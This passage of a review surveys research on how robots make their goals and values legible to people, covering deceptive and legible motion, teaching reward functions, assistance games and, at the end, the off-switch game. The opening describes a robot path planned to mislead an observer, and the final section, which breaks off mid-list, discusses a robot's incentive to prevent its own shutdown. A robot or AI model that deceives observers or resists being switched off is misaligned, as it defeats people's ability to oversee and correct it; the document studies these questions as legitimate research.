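In the two-bottle example, the robot wants the bottle on the right, at (3, 4). If its hand first moves one unit to the left, the observer's belief in the true goal falls from 0.50 to 0.23. If the hand moves straight ahead to (0, 4), it stays equally far from both bottles, and the belief remains at 0.50 until the hand turns. This path is 7 units long, compared with 5 for the direct path. The modeled observer is easy to fool because it expects the robot to move efficiently. Someone who suspected deception would interpret the same movement differently.

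The functional motion in the tea study shows how people react to misleading movement. The planner had no model of an observer, but the researchers had picked its least legible path. One participant said the robot "tricked me", and another thought it was "playing on purpose". One person preferred this version to the other two. Apparently, a robot can seem deceptive without any intention behind its motion, just because it moves inefficiently near a possible goal.

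A movement that is clear to one person in the room may be ambiguous to another. Someone facing the robot across the table can easily see its hand move sideways. From the end of the table, the two bottles are one behind the other, and the hand only appears to come closer or move away. A robot could use this difference in viewpoint to inform its partner while leaving a bystander unsure.

Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, address a related problem, that people miss a robot's signal if they are looking elsewhere. Their planner models where each observer is and what they can see, and places the legible part of the path within the intended person's view. They evaluated it online with 300 people, who watched videos of robot waiters from a customer's point of view.

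## How can a robot show what it values, and not only where it is heading?

A person watching a legible reach can tell which bottle the robot is reaching for, but not what it will do tomorrow if a wine glass stands between its hand and the bottle. To predict that, they need to know how the robot weighs passing close to the glass against taking a detour, which depends on the weights in its reward function.

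Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, studied how a robot can teach people these trade-offs by example. In one of their examples, a self-driving car must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. It brakes suddenly to merge behind another car, because speeding up to merge in front would be less safe. A passenger who knows that the car values safety far more than speed will expect this, but one who doesn't may be frightened. Seeing the car make a tight merge beforehand would help, because it has to give up either time or distance from other cars. Hours on an empty motorway would not prepare the passenger, because a cautious car and an aggressive one would both stay in their lane at the speed limit.

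### Choosing what to show

The method treats the person as an observer who does inverse reinforcement learning on the car. The car always drives as its reward function requires, so it can't exaggerate as a legible arm does. But it can choose which situations to demonstrate:

chosen situations = those that maximise P(true reward function | the car's best path in each situation)

Suppose a passenger thinks the car's penalty for cutting in front of someone is 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, all equally likely, and the true penalty is 2. On an empty road, all four reward functions lead to the same driving, so the probability the passenger gives to the true penalty stays at 0.25. Then the car has to merge, and it would lose 3 points for the delay if it dropped in behind the other car. It merges in front, as it would with a penalty of 1 or 2 but not with 4 or 8, and the probability rises to 0.50. In another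 merge, the car would lose only 1.5 points by dropping in behind. It brakes to do so, which rules out a penalty of 1 and leaves only the true value.

Comparing every possible set of situations would take too long, so the algorithm adds one situation at a time, choosing the one that raises the belief most. It stops after ten, or earlier if no other situation would help.

### How exact is the observer?

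The passenger in this example only noticed whether the car merged in front or behind. An exact observer would also notice the gap the car leaves when it merges in front, which might be 2.8 metres with a penalty of 1 and 3 metres with a penalty of 2. That observer could rule out every wrong reward function after the first merge. When Huang and colleagues assumed exact inference, their algorithm selected only one example.

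People can't judge distances on a road that well, so the researchers also tried approximate models. In some, the observer discards a reward function only if its best path is too far from the observed one. In others, the observer discards nothing, but considers a reward function less likely the further away its best path is:

P(observed path | reward function) ∝ exp(−λ × distance)

Here λ measures how sensitive the observer is to differences. The models also vary in how the observer judges distance:

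- By path, distance is the average physical gap between the two trajectories. An observer who overlooks gaps under half a metre can't tell penalties of 1 and 2 apart in the first merge, but easily rules out the cars that would have braked.
- By strategy, all paths that merge in front count as the same, and so do all paths that merge behind.
- By reward, distance is how many points worse the observed path is than the best path under the reward function in question. With a penalty of 4, merging in front costs 4 points and braking costs 3, so the distance is only 1. With λ = 1, this reward function keeps e⁻¹, or 0.37, of its weight, even though it would have made the car do something visibly different.

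The reward-based model with gradual weighting is mathematically the same as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, except that the imprecision comes from the observer instead of the demonstrator.

### What people learned from the examples

Huang and colleagues tested the models in a driving simulator with 21,216 motorway situations, each with three lanes and one other car. In the informative situations, the car had a choice between two strategies. Depending on the situation, it could merge in front of the other car or behind it, follow it or pass it, or respond to tailgating by speeding up or changing lanes.

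The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw examples chosen by the exact model or by one of five approximate ones, then picked which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. People also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. The rating was added to their score if the answer was correct and subtracted if it was wrong.

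People who saw more examples did not do better (r = 0.03), and most of the approximate models barely improved on the exact one. Judging distance by path worked best and judging it by reward worked worst, but this effect was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Examples from the best model, which judged distance by path and discarded reward functions that were too far off, led to significantly higher scores than the exact model's single example (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues picked this model as the best of five after seeing the scores, which makes a low p-value more likely.

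A passenger could also learn by riding in the car. To imitate this, another group saw the car in eight randomly chosen situations. The best model's examples led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact model's example seemed less useful than the random ones.

### Why one-sided examples mislead

Huang and colleagues found that people did well on tests of a strategy they had already seen. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, people who had watched the car merge behind others, but never in front, seemed to conclude that it always merges behind. For each kind of situation, the researchers counted the examples people had seen of the tested strategy. If there were none, they counted the examples of the opposite strategy as a negative number. This count correlated strongly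 with people's test scores (r = 0.83), though the researchers devised it after seeing the data.

People using inverse reinforcement learning would not make this mistake. An observer who rules out reward functions that don't fit the examples can only rule out wrong ones, so no example can lower their belief in the true one. Someone who understood the first merge above as a trade-off would expect the car to brake whenever the drawbacks of braking were small enough. The participants seem instead to have expected the car to repeat the manoeuvre in other situations. Huang and colleagues accept that their model of the observer is incomplete. They suggest that people may learn directly what the car does in each kind of situation, consider features the model leaves out, or predict the strategy first and then the exact path.

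The researchers then changed the algorithm to add examples of any strategy it had not yet shown. With this change, the best model's examples led to significantly higher scores than the random examples (p = 0.049), though Huang and colleagues note that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Random examples that covered all the strategies were not significantly better than ordinary random ones (p = 0.159). The researchers report a marginal overall effect of coverage (p = 0.07), but their test statistic (F = 1.82) would ordinarily give a p-value of about 0.18. The evidence for the complete method is therefore weak. The correlation is stronger evidence that one-sided examples mislead people.

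Research on teaching also suggests that people need contrasting examples. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) applies a theory of classroom learning in which students first see a concept repeated, then see it next to counter-examples. By this account, watching examples of a robot's movements, as people did in Dragan and Srinivasa's *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), is partly repetition.

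Other researchers have tried to choose demonstrations to suit what the learner already believes. The algorithm in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates which reward functions a person might have in mind and what they would therefore expect the robot to do. It then looks for demonstrations that are informative given those expectations, and introduces the features gradually so that the person doesn't have to learn every trade-off at once. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) points out that a sequence of demonstrations chosen in advance can't account for differences in how people learn.

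Contrast also helps people understand changes in a system's behaviour. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports an online study in which people saw demonstrations of a policy before and after an update, side by side. Pairs chosen to make the difference stand out helped people judge the update more accurately and predict how the policy would behave in other situations. They also made people less likely to assume that feedback always improves a system.

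### Showing the moments that matter

Someone supervising a robot may not need to understand its whole reward function. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that in most states it hardly matters what a robot does next, and that people should see what it does in the few where it matters a great deal. They measure this by comparing the best action with the average one:

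importance of a state = value of the best action − average value of all available actions

On a clear road, steering slightly left, going straight and steering slightly right might be worth 9, 10 and 9 points, so the importance is 0.67. If a slow car is just ahead and only steering left avoids a crash, the same actions might be worth 10, −50 and −50 points, so the importance is 40. A state is critical if its importance exceeds a chosen threshold.

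The values are the robot's own estimates, so its critical states can reveal its mistakes. A person might see the robot do the wrong thing in one of these states, or notice that it treats an empty pedestrian crossing as very important. They might also notice that the critical states leave out a situation that matters, such as having to stop for a pedestrian where there is no crossing. They could then refuse to use the robot, or be ready to take over in those situations.

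To find out which mistakes people notice, the researchers showed 72 people invented sets of critical states for the video game Pong. People trusted the robot significantly less when it made the wrong move in a critical state. Leaving out a critical state or including an unimportant one had no significant effect on their ratings, so people may overlook a danger that the robot failed to recognise. Almost half of those who saw a faultless set still said they would take control in a state similar to one they had seen the robot handle correctly.

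In the main study, 60 people compared two policies for a simulated car. The policies crashed about equally often, but one had trained for less time and failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. People saw either ten critical states for each policy, a one-minute recording, or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings were also higher for the better policy, but not significantly.

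People who saw the critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy than people in the other two groups. A supervisor could therefore get better at telling good policies from bad ones and still rely too much on a bad one. Huang and colleagues themselves worry most that the method puts a heavy burden on users, who must know the task well and work out what is missing from the examples.

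### Questions that show what the robot has learned

When a robot learns by asking people to choose between trajectories, its questions also affect what people think it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. The answer would tell the robot which height the person prefers, but the question would make the person think the robot still didn't know where the dishes go.

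Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble the behaviour it has learned. For each feature, their imagined observer compares the average and spread across the options in the question with the average and spread in the robot's learned behaviour:

P(question | what the robot has learned) ∝ exp(−sum of the squared differences)

Suppose the robot always stacks correctly (a stacking error of 0 with no spread) and expects to carry the dishes at a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A question showing two correct stacks, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches these values exactly. If one of the two paths misses the stack by 1 unit, the average error and its spread both rise to 0.5. The squared differences add up to 0.5, so this question is e^−0.5, or 0.61, times as probable as the first. After three such questions the ratio falls to 0.22, and the person has good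 reason to doubt that the robot can stack.

A question can also reveal a lot and teach the robot nothing. If one path starts low and ends high, and the other does the opposite, the person can see that the robot is unsure about height. But the average height is the same for both, so the answer doesn't help. Habibian and colleagues therefore have the robot add the two goals together:

score of a question = information the robot expects to gain + weight × person's belief in what the robot has actually learned

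As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions gradually become more revealing.

In an online survey, 50 people correctly identified which preferences the robot was still unsure about, but the survey included only revealing questions. Ten people then taught a real robot arm by answering both combined and purely informative questions. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing. They gave similar ratings to the behaviour the robot learned from each kind, but a study of ten people could have missed a difference.

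In a second study with ten other people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this when the robot asked the combined questions. When it asked purely informative questions, they were unsure whether it had learned any of the preferences, including the ones it had. They also taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. It was typically ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six combined questions, but with informative questions they answered all twelve without deciding that the robot was ready.

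### Explaining the reward function directly

If a robot's reward function has only a few features, and people understand them, the robot can show people the weight it gives each one. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) expected showing the weights to work best in simple settings and demonstrations to work better in complex ones.

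In the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), stating the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features, although people understood less and worked harder as that number grew. Giving people full or nearly full information also increased their mental effort. Grouping features into broader concepts was the next best approach, and it took less effort when the reward function was complex.

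In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured what people lose through this kind of simplification. They gave each square of a five-by-five grid a reward between −1 and 1, then showed people a coloured map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. If a region combines squares worth 0.8 and 1.0, the best single estimate is 0.9, and the average squared error, which the researchers call distortion, is 0.01. Fifty-one people took part, and the analysis excluded six. Each person ranked features by importance and drew the path they thought would collect the most reward.

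On a grid with randomly placed rewards, people's rankings and paths tended to be worse when distortion was higher (correlations of −0.83 and −0.68). More detailed maps tended to take more mental effort (0.53). On a grid where rewards fell steadily with distance from one square, distortion was similarly strongly correlated with rankings and paths (−0.97 and −0.63), but the correlation between detail and effort was weaker and not significant (0.23). In a second experiment, the reward depended on colour and the maps were harder to read. Distortion was related to people's rankings there, but not to their paths.

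People can therefore know what a robot values without being able to predict what it will do. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) separates these two kinds of understanding. Feature alignment is how closely a person's idea of the features and weights matches the robot's, and policy alignment is how closely the behaviour the person expects matches the robot's behaviour. A passenger might know that a car values safety above speed and still be wrong about whether it will brake at the next merge.

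Explaining individual decisions may also help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people tried to understand a system that had learned to play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing which kinds of reward the system expected, some saw maps of which parts of the game influenced its decisions, and some saw both. Only those who saw both understood the system significantly better than people who were given no explanation.

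Sanneman and Shah's larger aim is to help people who are teaching a robot their own preferences. They expect people to teach faster if they can see where the robot's reward function is still wrong. The grid and colour experiments didn't test this, because participants only had to learn fixed reward functions.

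## What changes when person and robot each know that the other is drawing inferences?

People who know that a robot is learning from them may act differently. Someone making coffee might open the cupboard where the spare coffee is, even though they don't need any, to show the robot where to find it. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would wrongly conclude that opening the cupboard was a mistake, or that the person likes opening it, because the method assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching.

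### A game in which only the person knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the idea that a robot could serve people by inferring their reward function and adopting it. One is that a robot serving someone who wants coffee would end up wanting coffee for itself. This flaw disappears if the robot's permanent objective is to maximise the person's reward, which it can do better as it learns what that reward is.

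The other flaw is that an efficient demonstration is usually a poor lesson. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup itself, even if the coffee turns out badly. Inverse reinforcement learning allows none of this because it treats the robot as a passive observer of an expert.

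Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore define value alignment as a game for two players, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Later researchers often call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible reward parameters, θ, such as the weights of the features
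- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ
- the probability of each starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, γ

At the start, the person learns θ and the robot does not. At every step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Neither is rewarded directly for teaching or learning, but both gain if the robot learns θ. Researchers later asked whether the robot's uncertainty about θ would lead it to let people switch it off.

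Economists study a similar situation, the principal-agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee. The employee has their own desires, whereas the robot in this game lacks only information about what the person wants. The definition of the game therefore assumes that engineers can build a robot that pursues the person's reward.

### Why the robot only has to remember its belief

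To work out the best way to play, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent can't see the whole state of the world. The agent receives clues, keeps a belief about what it can't see, and plans ahead based on that belief.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with the example of a person and a robot cooking together. If the person chooses ingredients based only on the recipe they want and the food already prepared, the robot can treat the person as part of its environment. The recipe is the hidden part of that environment's state, which the robot infers from the person's actions.

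A person who is teaching doesn't fit this description, because their actions also depend on what the robot will do in response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve this by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players before the person learns θ. The coordinator tells the robot what to do next and gives the person a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". It sees everything that both players see, so θ is the only thing it doesn't know. The coordinator's best plan gives the best pair of policies for the two players.

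The robot can therefore play optimally if it knows the current state and its own belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at that belief. This makes the game much easier to solve than most team problems, in which every player keeps collecting private information that the others have to reason about. It is still hard, because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from at each step. If the person has four possible actions and there are five recipes, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 rules.

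### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that the best demonstration may not be the best way to do the task. A person and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ to the person, and staples, each worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It initially considers every θ equally likely. After seeing what the person makes, it chooses the best option for the average of the values of θ that remain possible.

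Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected this expert behaviour would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. The person values those at 90 × 0.51 = 45.9.

If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at first. The robot concludes, slightly wrongly, that θ is exactly 0.5, since an expert would otherwise have no reason to make one of each. It then makes 50 of each, which is the right action and is worth 50 to the person, a gain of 4.1.

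We can work out when the balanced choice pays. One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips followed by 90 paperclips are worth 92θ. The balanced choice is at least as good as both if:

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ) and 51 ≥ 92θ, so 41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92

This range runs from about 0.446 to 0.554. Just outside it, at 0.445, the person would still slightly prefer the robot to make 50 of each (worth 50, compared with 49.95 for 90 staples). But they would lose 0.11 by telling the robot so, more than the 0.05 they would gain.

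A robot that expects people to behave like this will take one of each to mean that θ is somewhere in the range, not exactly 0.5. The average value of θ is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each. Neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, so the two policies are in equilibrium. The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best response to a robot that expects them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to stop behaving like experts and start teaching.

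### Teaching a simulated robot to navigate

They then tested how much teaching helps in a larger problem, with a simulated person and robot on a grid. The reward at each square depended on the square's distance from several landmarks, each with a weight between −1 and 1 that only the person knew. For the first half of the time, the person steered and the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and collected reward by itself, using weights it had inferred with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method.

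An expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. The robot learned where that square was, but little else. The instructive demonstrator chose a path by a different rule:

chosen path = the path that maximises reward − η × (difference in feature totals)²

The demonstrator tries to reduce the difference between the path's feature totals and the totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true weights. The robot infers the weights by matching feature totals, so a path with the expected totals leads it to roughly the right weights. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to reduce the difference. In one example, the instructive path visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's map of the rewards became much more accurate.

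The researchers compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, with 3 or 10 features. After instructive demonstrations, the robot lost less reward through its mistakes and estimated the weights more accurately. Instructive demonstrations improved the weight estimates more with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because there was less to teach.

They also varied the β that the robot assumed when it interpreted the demonstration, and teaching worked best at an intermediate value. At β = 0, the robot learns nothing. If β is very large, the robot predicts a perfect path, and many sets of weights share the same perfect path, so the person has no way to show which set is right. A robot that allows for some imperfection predicts slightly different behaviour for each set of weights, so the person can better show which set is right.

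These results show what a teacher could achieve by knowing exactly how the robot learns, as the simulated person did. Real users normally don't have that knowledge.

### Teaching, and expecting to be taught

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) use research on human teaching to predict how people would play the game. They call a person pedagogic if they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A robot is pragmatic if it expects this and interprets the actions accordingly, and literal if it assumes the person is simply doing the task. The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose those words and not others.

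*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and considers both answers equally likely. It watches a person who can reach their destination equally fast either way. If the grass is allowed, a literal person chooses at random, so they take the pavement half the time. If it is forbidden, they always take the pavement. A literal robot that sees them on the pavement therefore lowers the probability that the grass is allowed from 0.50 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 0.33.

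If walking on the grass were allowed, a pedagogic person would always do it to show the robot that it was. A pragmatic robot that sees someone on the pavement therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden. It learns more from the same walk because it considers what the person could have done instead.

In Fisac and colleagues' model, the person is noisily rational, but the value of an action includes what the robot will do after interpreting it:

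P(action | goal, robot's belief) ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the team, given how the robot will interpret it)

The robot uses this formula in Bayes' rule. The person's choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on what the person would choose. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, finding a choice and an interpretation at each step that are consistent with each other.

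In one test, set in a simulated kitchen, the person wants soup but the robot initially believes they want salad. Both recipes use tomatoes and toasted bread. Only salad needs spinach, and only soup needs puréed tomatoes, which the robot alone can make. On the second turn, the person does nothing. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it helps make soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but fails to infer the right recipe.

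With four recipes, all equally likely at first, the simulated pairs made the right one this often:

| Person's β | Expert person, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

When the person acts almost at random, neither approach works well. At β = 2.5, the pedagogic pair does about as well as a perfectly rational expert with a literal robot.

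### Solving larger games

Finding these solutions was slow even in a small kitchen. Malik and colleagues made it much faster by using the fact that the person knows everything about the game. Once a planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of the person's actions, it can directly calculate the person's best action for each recipe. It then has to compare only the robot's actions, not every rule the person might follow. The method also works for people who don't always choose the best action, as long as the probability of each action depends on its value.

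With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved problems with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

The solutions again included teaching. In one game, the person wanted either a sandwich, with two pieces of bread and one of meat, or a soup that also needed tomatoes. A person who wanted soup began with tomatoes, while one who wanted a sandwich did nothing on the first turn. Making bread would have helped more with the sandwich, but the robot could have taken it as a sign that the person wanted soup.

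Malik and colleagues also paired different kinds of simulated people with different kinds of robots, using four recipes. The results suggest that whether the person taught mattered more than whether the robot expected teaching. Averaged over all the robots, people who taught got the right recipe 94% of the time if they were perfectly rational and 91% if they were noisily rational. For people who ignored the robot's need to learn, the figures were 70% and 41%, respectively. When a noisily rational person taught, a literal robot that assumed perfect rationality succeeded 97% of the time, the same as the best pragmatic robot. Only the literal robot that expected noisy behaviour did clearly worse, at 75%.

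### Do people actually teach robots?

In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. They succeeded only slightly more often with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and not significantly so (p = 0.08). The pragmatic robot was significantly better when there were five recipes to tell apart, but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot.

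Each participant tried each number of recipes only once per robot, so the five-recipe result rests on 12 attempts with each robot. The experimenters had also told people that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not, which may have affected the ratings. Even so, many participants said they behaved much the same way with both. One had been "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with both robots.

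A robot's designer may not know whether its users will teach. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse, interpreting a teacher literally or interpreting an ordinary person as a teacher. They proved that the second is at least as bad in any game where both players receive the same reward. If V(person, robot) is the reward a pair can expect, then:

V(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ V(pedagogic, literal) ≥ V(literal, literal) ≥ V(literal, pragmatic)

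The inequalities follow from the definitions. The first holds because a pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, and the third because a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. In the example with the grass, a literal robot watching a teacher learns less than it could, and a pragmatic robot watching an ordinary person may become certain that the grass is forbidden because the person happened to take the pavement.

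Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations from 60 people, which Mark Ho and his colleagues had collected for a study published in 2016. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others also earned a bonus based on how many points a second person scored after watching their demonstration to learn which colours were safe. These teachers visited several safe colours and walked in loops over safe tiles more often than the first group did.

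As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot paired with ordinary people guessed the reward function significantly less accurately than a literal robot paired with teachers. But when people were teaching, the literal robot was also slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the pragmatic one. The pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage there, as it did in simulations with ideal teachers.

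One reason is that some people in the teaching group didn't behave as the pedagogic model predicts. That model was the best fit for only 70% of them, while the literal model was the best fit for 90% of the ordinary group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, since the pragmatic robot still did better in the simulation. People must also have departed from the model in other ways that nobody identified.

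Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring goals. Suppose that someone reaches for the left bottle three times and the right bottle six times. A third of the reaches for each bottle begin straight ahead, and the rest lean towards the bottle from the start. A robot that models this accurately, but initially considers the bottles equally likely, gives each a probability of 0.50 when the hand starts straight ahead. A second robot has the same initial belief but wrongly assumes that two-thirds of the reaches for the right bottle begin that way. It predicts movements less well, but it gives the right bottle a probability of 0.67, which is correct, because two of the three reaches that began straight ahead were for that bottle. The first robot's problem is its initial belief,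 which should have favoured the right bottle, so a better model of people could still help if the robot's other assumptions were sound.

Ho's teachers believed they were teaching another person, and people may teach robots differently. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of building robots that assume they are being taught. Malik and colleagues' simulations support this suggestion, since teaching helped even literal robots.

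### When a literal robot can't take a hint

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots on the grounds that a literal one may leave the person no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, a person who wants the first shape has to place their next block at the side. The second shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

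Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot initially gives it a probability of 0.25. The person places a block at the side. They would always do this if they wanted the first shape, and half the time if they wanted the second, so the literal robot's belief in the first shape rises to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.375), or 0.40. The robot still considers the second shape more likely, so it finishes that one. It would also have finished the second shape if the person had placed the block on top. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational one.

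A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have placed the block on top to make this clear. It therefore takes a block at the side as a request for the first shape, and the person gets what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this solution is optimal for games in which every goal can be matched to an action that distinguishes it from the others. The solution is also quick to compute. The robot starts with a model of a literal person, works out how a literal robot would respond, then how a person would teach that robot, and finally its own best response to that teaching.

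They argue that pragmatic robots respond better to people even if the robot's model of them is wrong. But in their own example, the pragmatic robot does worse when people aren't teaching. Suppose a quarter of people want the first shape, the rest want the second, and none of them are teaching. The literal robot always builds the second shape, so it is right 75% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right for everyone who wants the first shape, but half of those who want the second happen to place their block at the side, and it builds the wrong shape for them, so it is right only 62.5% of the time. This agrees with Milli and Dragan's ranking. Still, anyone who learns how the pragmatic robot interprets blocks can get either shape from it, whereas nobody can get the first shape from the literal robot.

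### Guessing what the robot believes

To teach well, a person also needs to know what the robot already believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that people can work this out, and treat any errors as noise. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead models a noisily rational person who has to estimate the robot's belief from its actions.

The simulated person keeps 100 guesses about what the robot believes. After each turn, the person updates every guess as the robot would update its belief, then checks how well the guess predicts what the robot did next. The person copies the guesses that predict well, and the others tend to disappear. Engineers call this method a particle filter and use it for tasks such as tracking moving objects.

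In two simulated tasks, cooking and moving around a grid, the method inferred people's preferences more accurately than three other algorithms, including two versions of Malik and colleagues'. But the simulated person's behavior depended on the algorithm being tested. The person used the algorithm's model of the two players' joint values if it had one, and otherwise considered only their own actions. The comparison therefore shows which pair of player models worked best together, and a real person might not behave like any of the simulated ones.

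Li and colleagues also varied the person's β in the cooking task. At β = 0.5, the person's estimate of what the robot believed never settled on the right answer. It did so after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10, though even 80 steps is a long time for someone making dinner. Yet the robot ended up with a more accurate belief about the person's preferences at β = 5 than at β = 10. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are less likely to take actions that teach the robot. Knowing what the robot thinks is apparently not enough if the person does little to correct it.

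The method keeps part of the assumption it was meant to remove. When the robot plans and updates its belief, it treats the person's estimate of that belief as correct, on the grounds that the two will eventually match. It does this even early on, when the person is most likely to be wrong about the robot.

### Agreeing on what the signals mean

A person and a robot can each learn a policy that belongs to an optimal pair and still fail together if the two policies come from different pairs. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red button and a blue button who wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is that each button stands for the object of the same colour. The opposite convention works just as well if both follow it, because a person who expects the blue button to bring the red object will press blue to get it. If the person follows one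 convention and the robot follows the other, the robot brings the wrong object every time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem open. They assume a coordinator who gives both players their policies in advance. They acknowledge that nobody can program a person, but they think the solutions might help train people to be better teachers. Fisac and colleagues point out that people often settle on whichever convention stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. A robot would need to know what stands out to people, and the mathematics of the game doesn't include that information.

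Another approach is to let the players learn from experience. A post on the forum LessWrong, *general cooperative inverse rl convergence*, gives a theorem that a suitable robot and a person will come close to an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the person can teach the robot, which the post calls "somewhat cheating" because it combines many steps into one. Both players may also do poorly at an equilibrium.

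*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for players who meet repeatedly and learn separately. It limits how far their total reward can fall short of 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, this shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4). If the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the robot, it grows only like √T. Ignoring constants, the limit after 10,000 rounds is about 1,000 points without the code and 100 with it. The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, so it doesn't cover people who learn in their own way.

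## Would a robot that is unsure of its goal let people stop it?

A robot with the wrong goal is less dangerous if people can switch it off. In a radio talk in 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing raised the possibility of controlling thinking machines by cutting their power at strategic moments. But a robot could resist this even without a survival instinct. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that.

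The robot in an assistance game, by contrast, is unsure of the reward it is trying to maximise. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether this uncertainty would give the robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

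- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U.
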